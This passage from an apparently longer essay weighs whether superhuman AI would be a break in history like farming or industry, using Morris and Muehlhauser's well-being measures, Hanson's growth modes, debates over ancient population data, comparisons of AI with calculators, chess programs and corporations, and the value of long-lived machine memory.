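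Morris needed traits that he could compare across cultures and that had left evidence. He rejected the quality of art and literature, for example, because people from different cultures judge them differently. He used the size of the largest city as a measure of organisation, since a very large city is hard to feed and govern. His evidence on the ancient Mediterranean includes lead pollution and shipwrecks.

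Morris scores only the most developed part of the West and of the East, rather than averaging over the whole world, and these core regions shift over time. The Western core stayed around the eastern end of the Mediterranean until about 1400, apart from five centuries in which the Roman Empire extended it to Italy. It then moved north and west through Europe and had reached North America by 2000. Morris argues that an average for the whole West in 1900 would lump industrial England together with Mexican peons and Australian ranchers. Scoring only the cores is reasonable for comparing East and West, but it means the index follows whichever region is ahead. We can use it to date a change in the leading region, but it is little help in dating when the change reached most people.

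Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* borrows two of Morris's traits for a broader comparison. It uses six measures of well-being that Muehlhauser could extend back to 1000 BCE: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people outside extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. War-making capacity stands for technological power in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers and goods.

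All six measures bend sharply upwards shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the pre-industrial period, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. In 1990 prices, world income per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

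In a shorter post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser recalls that his school history books focused on the wheel, writing, money, the Reformation and the fall of Rome. He thinks each chapter could have ended with a note that human well-being stayed about the same. He is guessing about the wheel and writing, which are older than his charts.

Part of the contrast comes from how he drew the lines, three of which are nearly flat before 1800 because he assumed they were. He had no yearly data on life expectancy or poverty before the nineteenth century, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracies starts in 1800, and he set all earlier years to zero. But the rise after 1800 rests on much better records, and the earlier estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for the contrast to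 disappear. He also found no usable long-run data on happiness, trust or relationships, which is a more serious gap.

The measures also recover quickly from catastrophes. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7 percent of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5 percent. Neither had a lasting effect on the trends, so neither was a break in history by these measures. He guesses that reversing the gains since 1800 might take the loss of 15 percent of humanity within three decades.

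Farming is too old for Muehlhauser's charts, but it shows that an extreme change can greatly increase the population while leaving individuals worse off. In *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) writes that about 10,000 foragers eventually became 200 million farmers, but that the people who took up farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal. After 1800, population and individual welfare rose together. Anyone who predicts extreme effects from superhuman machines should say whether they mean effects on totals or on individual welfare, since output could soar while most people's lives got worse.

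### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) looked for breaks in the growth of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* describes the last two million years as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady rate of growth. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest until it dominates.

He fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output. In the simpler one, the modes grow side by side and total output is their sum. The other has a setting that lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

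| Mode | Simple sum | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Doubles every 230,000 years | Doubles every 224,000 years |
| Farming | Every 860 years; dominant from 4700 BCE | Every 909 years; dominant from 4856 BCE |
| No clear name | Every 58 years; dominant from 1730 | Not needed |
| Industry | Every 15 years; dominant from 1903 | Every 6.3 years; dominant from 2020 |

An economy that doubles every *D* years grows by 2^(1/*D*) − 1 each year. Doubling every 900 years is about 0.08 percent a year and doubling every 15 years is about 4.7 percent, so the rate rose about sixty-fold. Over a forty-year working life, the farming economy would grow by about 3 percent, and the industrial one would grow to more than six times its starting size. These figures are for total output, which rises with population as well as income.

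The flexible model combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the result is the ordinary sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. Hanson's best-fit value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while farming helped industry by freeing workers for factories, and industry helped farming by improving its tools.

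The industrial transition is so gradual in this model that the new mode does not overtake the old one until 2020. Hanson sees that this is awkward, because most of the economy stopped being agricultural long before then. If the model is right, the "old" mode must include much of what we normally call industry. He tentatively suggests that the new mode is instead science, with its networks of specialists who publish for one another. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and at that time world output took around a century to double. If the new mode is science, printing may have mattered most because it made journals possible, which would help explain why the economic measures didn't move for so long after Gutenberg.

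### Extrapolating to a next mode

Hanson then asks what would happen if a future transition resembled the earlier ones. In the flexible model, each new mode doubled about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

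The evidence for this is thin. Human history contains only two such transitions, too few to show how much transitions vary. Hanson gets a third only by including brain size, which he concedes is not a measure of output. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of model. The simple sum fits the data almost as well as the flexible model, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. If industry produced as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the flexible model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996.

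Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the flexible model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum came close, but industrial growth was already under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model can project a transition in progress. Forecasting the next mode is harder because it requires predicting a transition before it starts.

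In the May 2000 version, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote in the abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. He has since repeated the prediction in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, where he expects an economy that doubles every month or faster. But he also calls the data on foragers and early farmers pretty poor, so the pattern still seems to be only weak evidence for such a change.

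### Farming took thousands of years to spread

The four criteria do not require a change to be sudden. The best reason for this is farming, which hardly anyone disputes was a break, though no farmer could have noticed the change in a lifetime. As *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out, when the people of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering. In Hanson's models, farming took several thousand years to make up most of the world economy. A farming population that doubles every 900 years takes about 6,000 years to grow a hundredfold.

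Nuclear weapons arrived faster than anything else in the table. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The weapons mostly affected war and diplomacy, so the speed of a change is a poor guide to its breadth.

### Guesses about the ancient past

Histories of growth depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. DeLong introduces his long-run figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tried to find the source of the estimates in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who argued that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

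The problem also affects the work of DeLong, Hanson and Muehlhauser. Hanson explains that DeLong used the same population estimates as Kremer and inferred ancient incomes from them by assuming that faster population growth meant higher income. Hanson built his modes on DeLong's series, replacing only the figures before 10,000 BCE, and Muehlhauser took his income figures from the same series. These studies share the same guesses about the early farming era, so their agreement about that period is not independent confirmation.

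Standard estimates show growth speeding up after the year 1. In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano noted that this result depends on the population estimate for that one year, and that an error by a factor of 1.5 would be enough to change it. The real error could easily be larger.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. In his reply to Garfinkel, David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, writes the growth rate as *g* = *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer found a *B* of 1, while Roodman estimates about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. Using DeLong's data, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

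If one equation describes growth under both farming and industry, the industrial revolution continued an existing pattern at a higher speed, and history has had fewer breaks than most people think. Garfinkel found very little support for that view. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off transition around the industrial revolution at least as well. Roodman's model lends his position some support. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 had roughly a one-in-ten chance under the model. Roodman considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are behind us. Christiano still prefers the smooth curve, because Hanson's model of three growth modes needs more adjustable parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly.

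Other economists doubt that growth is exponential even within a period. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) reports strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. In this account, there is no steady growth rate to define a mode, and there are three breaks since 1650, compared with one in Hanson's flexible model.

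Nobody in this dispute denies that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. They disagree about whether that rise was one of a series of similar jumps, as Hanson's extrapolation requires. The table's score for the industrial revolution is therefore much more reliable than any forecast that treats it as the latest in such a series.

### Milestones chosen by hand

Some writers plot famous events instead of growth data. Kurzweil's best-known chart shows the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. Korotayev (2018) reanalysed Kurzweil's series, from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Choosing which of thousands of events to include in such a series requires judgement. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of failing to define his terms precisely, check his data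 carefully or estimate his uncertainties.

Modis tried to reduce the arbitrariness by merging the lists of twelve respected sources with one of his own into a set of "canonical milestones", according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. The S-curve he fitted to them peaks around 1990, which would mean that change has been slowing down since. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2013) calculated that an exponential curve would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he added that the exponential curve had predicted milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve puts the next one around 2033.

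The exponential curve was clearly wrong about 2025. We can be less sure that 2015 and 2018 had no milestone, because people often recognise milestones only later. A historian in 2100 might decide that modern machine learning began in roughly those years. Modis's count, like Kurzweil's, depends on his choice of events.

Merging lists does not help if all of them have the same bias. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has warned that history may seem to speed up because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A simple check is to see where a list's entries cluster. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente's leaps cluster in the last hundred years, and a scholar writing in 1500 would probably have produced a list that clustered around 1500. Muehlhauser's measures are less vulnerable to this bias, because a one-year gain in life expectancy counts the same however well people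 remember the period.

### What people could see at the time

People who live through a break can make the opposite mistake and notice nothing unusual. According to Crafts's estimates, cited in an Econlib article, British income per person in 1970 dollars was about $400 in 1760, $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860. It grew by less than 0.2 percent a year until 1800, about 0.5 percent a year from then until 1830, and about 1.6 percent a year from 1830 to 1860. The usual dates for Britain's industrial revolution are 1760 to 1830, so it was nearly over before average incomes began to rise quickly.

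A forty-year-old in 1800 had seen average income rise by 7.5 percent since birth, and a few bad harvests could easily have hidden that. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would tend to keep most people poor, and recent experience gave him little reason to think otherwise. AIER, an American think tank, cites research finding that British living standards stagnated or fell slightly in the second half of the eighteenth century. Income per person then rose by 32 percent between 1800 and 1850. That is slower than Crafts's figures imply, but both sets of estimates put the improvement late. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* warns that the choice of dates, or of a national or global view, can radically change how historians interpret the period.

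A new kind of production barely affects national averages while it is still small. Hanson suggests looking for activities that already grow at what will become the new rate, as scientific journals did in 1750. But he identified journals with two and a half centuries of hindsight, and he admits that most fast-growing activities slow down before they can change the whole economy. An observer in 1760 might have listed a dozen booming trades with no way to tell which mattered. Economists who search today's national accounts for the effects of AI are in a similar position, and they cannot determine from flat figures whether a break is coming.

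### No single technology caused either revolution

Even with better data, the causes would still be in question. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit both great revolutions to clusters of technologies, and Muehlhauser reports that historians seem to agree that the industrial revolution needed several factors, though they disagree about which ones. The ancient Greek and Roman world had some of the likely factors but did not have an industrial revolution. Archimedes and a few others tested mathematical predictions by experiment, Heron built a working steam engine, and an unknown inventor made an analogue computer that could add and subtract the speeds of rotating parts.

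Heron's engine makes it harder to credit a future break to machines alone. It had the property that people usually consider crucial to steam power, but it changed almost nothing, presumably because other conditions were missing. Superhuman machines might also need cheap energy, large investments, capable robots and permissive laws before they changed much, and historians could then reasonably credit the machines and these conditions together.

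That would not refute the claim, because the test for difference in kind does not require machines to act alone. Heron's engine could not design better metalwork or find a cheaper fuel, so its development had to wait until people did. A superhuman machine, however, might work out some of the missing pieces itself, which none of the six technologies in the table could do.

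## Comparing superhuman cognition with earlier tools and organisations

People have used aids to thinking for thousands of years. Writing keeps facts that nobody could remember, calculators do sums that few people could do in their heads, and companies and governments solve problems that no individual could. Under the test for difference in kind, a technology must have a property that no earlier technology had in any degree. Superhuman machines that only did more of the same would fail this test, however large their effects. "Greater-than-human cognition" is too broad to identify such a property, since pocket calculators already outperform people at long division. Applying the test therefore requires specifying exactly which property the machines are supposed to have.

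### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms a superhuman mind could take. The definitions in the table follow his wording as quoted in Chen's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023).

| Form | Definition | What earlier things had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | It does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. | Computers are far faster than people at any procedure that someone has written down. | They could not do the rest of what a mind does. |
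| Collective | It consists of many smaller minds, and its performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of any current system. | Language, writing, markets, companies and states all join many minds together. | No existing group qualifies, because existing groups set the standard. |
| Quality | It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. | Chess programs find moves that no player would have found. | They could do so only in chess. |

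Speed is the easiest form of superhuman cognition to picture. Bostrom's example is a detailed computer simulation of someone's brain, called a whole brain emulation, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is about right, since a million eight-hour days add up to more than 900 years of unbroken thought. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a less careful passage of his, in which a mind running at ten thousand times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A cup falls a metre in less than half a second, which would seem to that mind like about 75 minutes.

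The argument for such speeds starts from the fact that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This comparison leaves out how many cycles a thought would take. Speed also only multiplies existing ability. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, wrote that engineers who could model an insect's intelligence and then got a million times more memory and processing speed would have "a lot of very fast insects".

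Collective intelligence has the longest history. According to Chen, Bostrom counts language, writing and printing among humanity's past gains in it, along with larger populations and better ways of organising people. No existing group meets his definition of collective superintelligence, because it requires performance far above any current system. But that standard rises as groups improve. By the standards of foragers in 10,000 BCE, modern science would easily qualify as a collective superintelligence, though it took thousands of years to develop.

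Superhuman quality of thought has no precedent in technology outside narrow tasks. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains in *Superintelligence 5* that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it would not necessarily be better or faster at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals, which came from evolution rather than engineering.

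Grace also describes his distinction between direct and indirect reach. A mind's direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach adds the tasks it could do by first creating another kind of mind. The three forms have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. If people can build superhuman machines, they already have this indirect reach too. The differences between the forms seem to disappear in the long run, but without an intelligence explosion, a machine might keep roughly its original abilities for decades, and its direct reach would largely determine what it could do in that time.

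### Writing and calculators

A book helps when someone reads it and draws conclusions, and a calculator helps when someone chooses the sum and decides what the answer means. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called this kind of help intelligence amplification. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also thought amplification was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans.

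Even simple aids change what people can find out. Hardly anyone can multiply two forty-digit numbers mentally, but any patient adult can do it on paper, which holds the intermediate results while the person carries out each step. Writing therefore let people reach conclusions beyond the unaided mind long before computers existed.

Calculators take over some of the steps as well. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations that machines now do. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the calculator "a genius in math" and points out that a search engine stores every word on billions of web pages, which no person could memorise. Machines have therefore had some superhuman abilities for decades, so superhuman ability is not in itself new.

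A calculator depends on its user to choose the problem, divide it into steps and judge the result, so the user's limits restrict what the two can do together. If an accountant's calculator became a thousand times faster, she would finish the annual accounts at almost the same time, because finding the receipts and deciding how to classify them takes most of her time. A machine that did the whole intellectual job would not be limited by its user. This independence is a better candidate for the new property, since writing and calculators don't have it at all.

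### Chess programs

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Programs have since improved, and no champion now has a realistic chance against the best of them. Millions of people still play chess, and the superiority of computers at it has changed very little outside the game.

Superhuman thinking in one field is not enough for a break in history. A chess program does the whole job of choosing a move, from evaluating the position to planning ahead, without human help, and it sometimes picks a move that no grandmaster would have considered. If doing one whole job better than any person were enough, the break would have come in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

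But chess is an unusually isolated field. Its rules never change, everything relevant is on the board, and hardly anything else depends on who wins. Arithmetic is also a narrow skill, but machines that were superhuman at it changed banking, engineering and war because so many other activities use it. A machine that was superhuman only at finding flaws in software would be about as narrow as Deep Blue and much more dangerous. Narrow superiority can therefore matter, although chess shows that being better than people isn't enough by itself.

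Chess programs also weaken the claim that superhuman machines would be the first to reach conclusions no person could have reached. Steam engines lost marks for novelty in the table of past changes because an ancient device already turned heat into motion, so superhuman machines should lose marks because of chess programs. But chess programs could not do the whole job across many fields, or use an idea from one field to solve a problem in another. Any new property of superhuman machines would have to involve this breadth.

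### Companies and states

Large companies and governments employ engineers, lawyers, accountants and designers who together know far more than any one of them. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* notes that firms can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Many of these organisations also outlive their founders. If they already out-think and outlast individuals, then people have lived among long-lived superhuman intelligences for centuries, and machines would only add more of them.

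In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that organisations are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That example is now dated, because anyone can have something like that conversation with a language model trained on scientific papers.

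AISafety.info compares corporations with each of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form, because they do very well at work that divides into many human-sized pieces. They lack speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality, since ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

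Not every great discovery needs an Einstein. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter pointed out that Watson and Crick were competing with rivals around the world to find the structure of DNA, and that anyone with the right tools could have found it within months. An organisation can solve a problem like that by employing enough competent people, but it has more trouble when one person has to understand the whole problem at once.

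This suggests that organisations cannot exceed what their members understand between them. Hanson allowed in 1998 that one person can perhaps cope with only so much complexity, but he saw no such limit for humanity, because groups already run systems too complex for any one member. He was right that groups can do this, since airliners fly even though nobody understands every part of one. But someone has to understand each part, and others have to understand how the parts fit together. Adding staff does not help with an idea that cannot be divided into parts small enough for one person to understand.

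Science may show what happens as a collective grows. In the same discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, which would mean the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed a shortage of attention, because researchers have time to read only so many papers and so most new work goes unnoticed. A graphene researcher disagreed. He wrote that the discoverers of graphene had done a fairly simple experiment, but that each of his own experiments had been much harder than the last because the easy ones were gone.

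Goetz's estimate depends on lists of advances, which are as open to bias as any hand-picked milestones. The graphene researcher's explanation may also account for much of the decline. But nobody can read everything in a large field, and this shortage of attention is a real drawback of dividing thought among many people. A machine that could read the whole field and use all of it at once would avoid that problem, but it would still have to do the harder experiments.

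Organisations are also slow compared with their members. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retail chain Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person. The company used its greater intelligence earlier, to hire and train that employee, which may have taken months or years. A fast machine could do that kind of planning during the theft.

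An organisation also needs its members' consent. A government's policy can fail if officials ignore it, soldiers refuse to enforce it or clerks leak it to the newspapers. A machine made up of many copies of one program might have no such dissenters. Bostrom expected that copies could share the same goals, and that some kinds of AI could also share memories. Such a machine could carry out its plans without first securing agreement among its copies, though how much authority people would give it is a separate question.

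The comparison with companies becomes weaker if companies replace their staff with machines, because the limits that came from human members would gradually disappear. Such a firm would keep its name, property and legal rights, so superhuman machines might enter society as familiar companies. If states count as superhuman intelligences, the comparison is also not very reassuring, because the growth of states changed how people lived, worked and fought.

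An organisation has a wide range of knowledge, but no single member uses all of it. A person can apply everything they know to one problem, but knows little of what humanity knows. A machine with greater-than-human cognition might combine the organisation's range with the person's ability to think about everything they know at once. Encyclopaedias cover every field without combining anything, and chess programs combine a great deal within a single field. A critic could object that a new combination of old properties is not a new property. The combination would count as a new property if it let the machine solve problems that neither people nor organisations could, and the Einstein example gives some reason to think it might.

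### Whether people could understand such minds

Vinge gave a different reason for expecting a break, which was that people could no more understand superhuman minds than goldfish can understand people. He was still using the comparison in 2008, when he told Orban in an interview that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*). If the comparison is right, superhuman minds would clearly differ in kind from earlier tools and organisations, because no calculator or government has ever been as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish.

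Hanson's 1998 reply disputed Vinge's apparent assumption that creatures can be ranked from stupid to clever and that none can understand another much higher in the ranking. Hanson argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and far more restricted ones, and humans are already on the general side. Researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and Hanson saw little reason to doubt that people could develop or learn whatever new concepts superhuman minds required.

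Damien Sullivan, another participant in the discussion, made a similar argument about hardware. A computer with sixteen megabytes of memory can hold far more than one with four kilobytes, but both are general computers. He wrote that one has to compare a computer with a wristwatch to find a qualitative difference. Sullivan thought only faith could support the belief that such a gap separates humans from superhuman minds. In his view, an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time and data.

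"Given enough time" is a large qualification. Arguing against people who expect to reproduce human thought in silicon, Kelly points out that all general-purpose computation is equivalent only if memory and time are unlimited, which they never are in a real machine. The same reservation applies to understanding. No person can follow an argument that would take 300 years to work through, even if it is possible in theory.

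Suppose a machine does a thousand years of intellectual work in a day, as in Bostrom's example, and that its work is as easy to read as a doctoral thesis. A thesis that takes four years to write might take a week to read, so reading is about 200 times faster than writing. One person would need about five years to read a day's output, but about 1,250 people could read it in one working day. By this rough estimate, a large institute could keep up, which supports Hanson's view that groups can understand what individuals cannot. But each reader would know only a small part of the work, so the institute might still miss connections the machine had made.

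Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he still believed the stronger claim on intuition. He had also begun to take seriously a less extreme possibility, that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one but draw on an enormous society of unconscious processes. Such a mind would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson accepted that radically different styles of thought might exist, and he had little objection to the milder claim that progress would become less understandable.

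The two men were partly talking about different kinds of understanding. Programmers know how a chess program works, and anyone who knows the rules can see that it has won, but even a grandmaster may be unable to explain why a particular move was good. With superhuman machines, people might likewise understand the design and be able to check many of the results, but have to take the reasoning on trust.

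People have relied on things they could not explain before. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works. With superhuman machines, such gaps in understanding might be much more common, and people might never close some of them. That would be a serious change, but one of degree, so the difficulty of understanding the machines is weak evidence that they differ in kind.

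### Kelly's argument against a ladder of intelligence

Kelly rejects the idea of greater-than-human cognition itself. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. Squirrels can remember where they hid several thousand acorns for years, which few people could do. Kelly also thinks human intelligence is a specialised bundle of abilities that evolved to keep our species alive, rather than a general ability.

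This is a good objection to drawing human and machine intelligence as two lines on one graph. It is less of a problem for the definition of greater-than-human cognition used here, which requires only that the machine outperform the best people at each of most intellectual tasks. That doesn't require a combined score or a decision about whether chemistry is worth more than poetry. "Most tasks" is still vague because it depends on how someone divides up intellectual work, but a very wide lead would meet the definition under almost any reasonable division.

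Kelly also doubts that one machine could have such a lead. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

He may be right about the trade-offs, but a general machine would only have to beat people, not specialised machines. The analogy with physical machines also fits poorly with the claim that no break is coming. Machines transformed the economy in the nineteenth century even though no single machine outdid the human body at everything. A collection of specialist minds could transform intellectual work in the same way.

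Kelly's argument does more to weaken the claim that superhuman cognition would differ in kind from earlier tools. If AI consists of thousands of specialised systems, each superhuman at one job, then it resembles a set of calculators or chess programs with a wider range. Defending the claim would require showing that these systems worked together well enough to produce a new kind of thinking. Kelly allows for something like this when he predicts complex "societies" of different modes of thought that solve problems people cannot. He would call them alien instead of superhuman, but that would not reduce their effects.

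Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum intelligence. Chess gives one reason to doubt that they are, since the best human players turned out to be well below the best possible play. Unlike the human brain, a computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull and can fill a building. Kelly's essay lists about two dozen imaginable minds, including one that can make a mind greater than itself but can go no further. That would be one way to get a superhuman machine without an intelligence explosion.

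His last objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the answer depends on experiments that no one has done. This limits what superhuman cognition could achieve, but does not make it ordinary. The limit may matter less in mathematics, where much of the work is thinking.

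### Answering questions and choosing them

Researchers can test Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about political forecasting and persuasion by having machines compete against trained people. A clear win for the machines would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence, but a forecasting contest tests only part of an analyst's work. The organisers choose the questions, and later events settle the answers. An analyst who advises a government also has to notice which questions are worth asking.

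Examinations in mathematics and science set definite questions with answers that someone can check. They don't test the ability to decide which experiments are worth doing and whether the results mean anything, which open-ended research also requires.

The hypothetical new machines would differ from calculators because they would do the whole intellectual job, including choosing which questions to answer. If machines keep improving at answering questions but not at choosing them, they will remain closer to very powerful calculators than to independent thinkers, even after they surpass every mathematician at solving problems.

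## Working out what a long operating lifetime adds

A machine that chose its own questions and answered them better than any person could might still change very little if its owner replaced it after a year. The claim of a qualitative break therefore depends on the machines lasting. Durability alone is not new. Medieval cathedrals are still used for services, and NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, were still sending back data more than forty-five years later. According to an article in the business magazine strategy+business, Jericho has been a city for more than 10,500 years.

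Intelligence does not bring long life, either. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) points out that the lineages that have survived longest on Earth lack general intelligence, and that cleverer species have been no more likely to survive mass extinctions. General intelligence has also given humans the means to destroy themselves. Expecting a superhuman machine to last therefore requires some reason besides its intelligence.

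### Five things that can last

An AI system could last for centuries in five different senses, and the claim does not need all of them.

| What lasts | Example | Does the claim need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The computers on board the Voyager probes | No. Owners can move a program to new computers. |
| Stored program | A language model's saved weights, the numbers it learned in training | Partly. A saved program does nothing until someone runs it, and a successor could take over its memory. |
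| Running process and its memory | A diagnostic system that remembers every patient it has seen | Yes. Without its memory, the machine gains nothing from its age. |
| Goals | A system that enforces the same treaty for centuries | Only if the machine is supposed to hold society to those goals. |
| Institution | The company or state that owns the machine | Partly. Someone has to supply electricity and repairs, but the owner can change. |

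Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system for thirty years, replacing the model every two years and giving each new one its predecessor's case notes. At the end, the model is at most two years old, but its notes cover thirty years. Another hospital might keep the original model for thirty years and wipe its notes every night, so that it never has more than one day's notes to draw on.

### Experience without retirement

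A surgeon might start to practise at thirty and retire at sixty-five. Over 210 years, a hospital would employ six surgeons in a row, and each would have to learn the job from teachers, books and practice. A machine that ran for the whole period would have seen the patients of all six, with no breaks for retraining. In its two-hundredth year, it could compare an outbreak with one from its fifth year that no living doctor had seen.

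Written records already carry some experience from one generation to the next, but they are incomplete. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that we can read the Bible but cannot work out what its writers would have thought about moral problems that new technologies have created, because they recorded too few of their views. If someone preserved a whole mind, later generations could ask it about such problems.

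A long-lived machine could answer new questions from its own experience of events centuries earlier, and this ability is the best candidate for a new property that a long lifetime might supply. Books preserve only the answers already written in them. Courts and universities can answer new questions, but they last by replacing their members, so nobody on the US Supreme Court remembers 1789.

We can test whether the lifetime itself matters by supposing that the hospital replaces its machine every three years with an equally capable one that takes over all the records. If the new machine gives the same advice as the old one would have, the result is due to the records rather than the long lifetime. A lot of knowledge is lost when one human expert replaces another. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she cannot write that sense down for her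 successor. A machine's memory is already data, so a successor might be able to use nearly all of it. One long-lived machine may then be little better than a series of short-lived ones, although a successor with a very different design might not be able to read its predecessor's memory.

### Very old people with young bodies

Long-lived people could also supply long memory. In 2007, Vinge hoped for "young old people" who would stay healthy for centuries. He rejected the common objection that a society full of old people would stagnate, because it assumes that they would be frail. He compared them with the oldest members of the earliest human tribes, who were between 35 and 65 and may have given their groups an advantage. He admitted that nobody knows what very old people with young bodies would be like. In his golden age, societies would find out gradually, through gentle experiments with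 longer lives.

A person who did not age would still have accidents. If their risk of death stayed at 0.1 percent a year, roughly that of a young American adult now, they would live about 1,000 years on average, long enough to remember the founding of most modern states. Such people would have no backups and could learn only as fast as humans do, but they would provide much of the foresight that people hope to get from long-lived machines.

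Death may also do some good. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and he thinks moral progress may work the same way. But old scientists delay new ideas mainly because they control jobs and journals. A 500-year-old scientist or machine would therefore be much less of an obstacle without that control.

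A machine that had watched one civilisation for a thousand years would still have only one history to learn from, just as a person would. Vinge worried that humanity has only a single experiment to learn from. He pointed out that nobody can tell from their own life which diet is safest, but a study like the one in Framingham, which has followed thousands of people for decades, can provide guidance. He hoped that settlements in space would eventually give humanity many separate histories to compare.

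### Copying and repair

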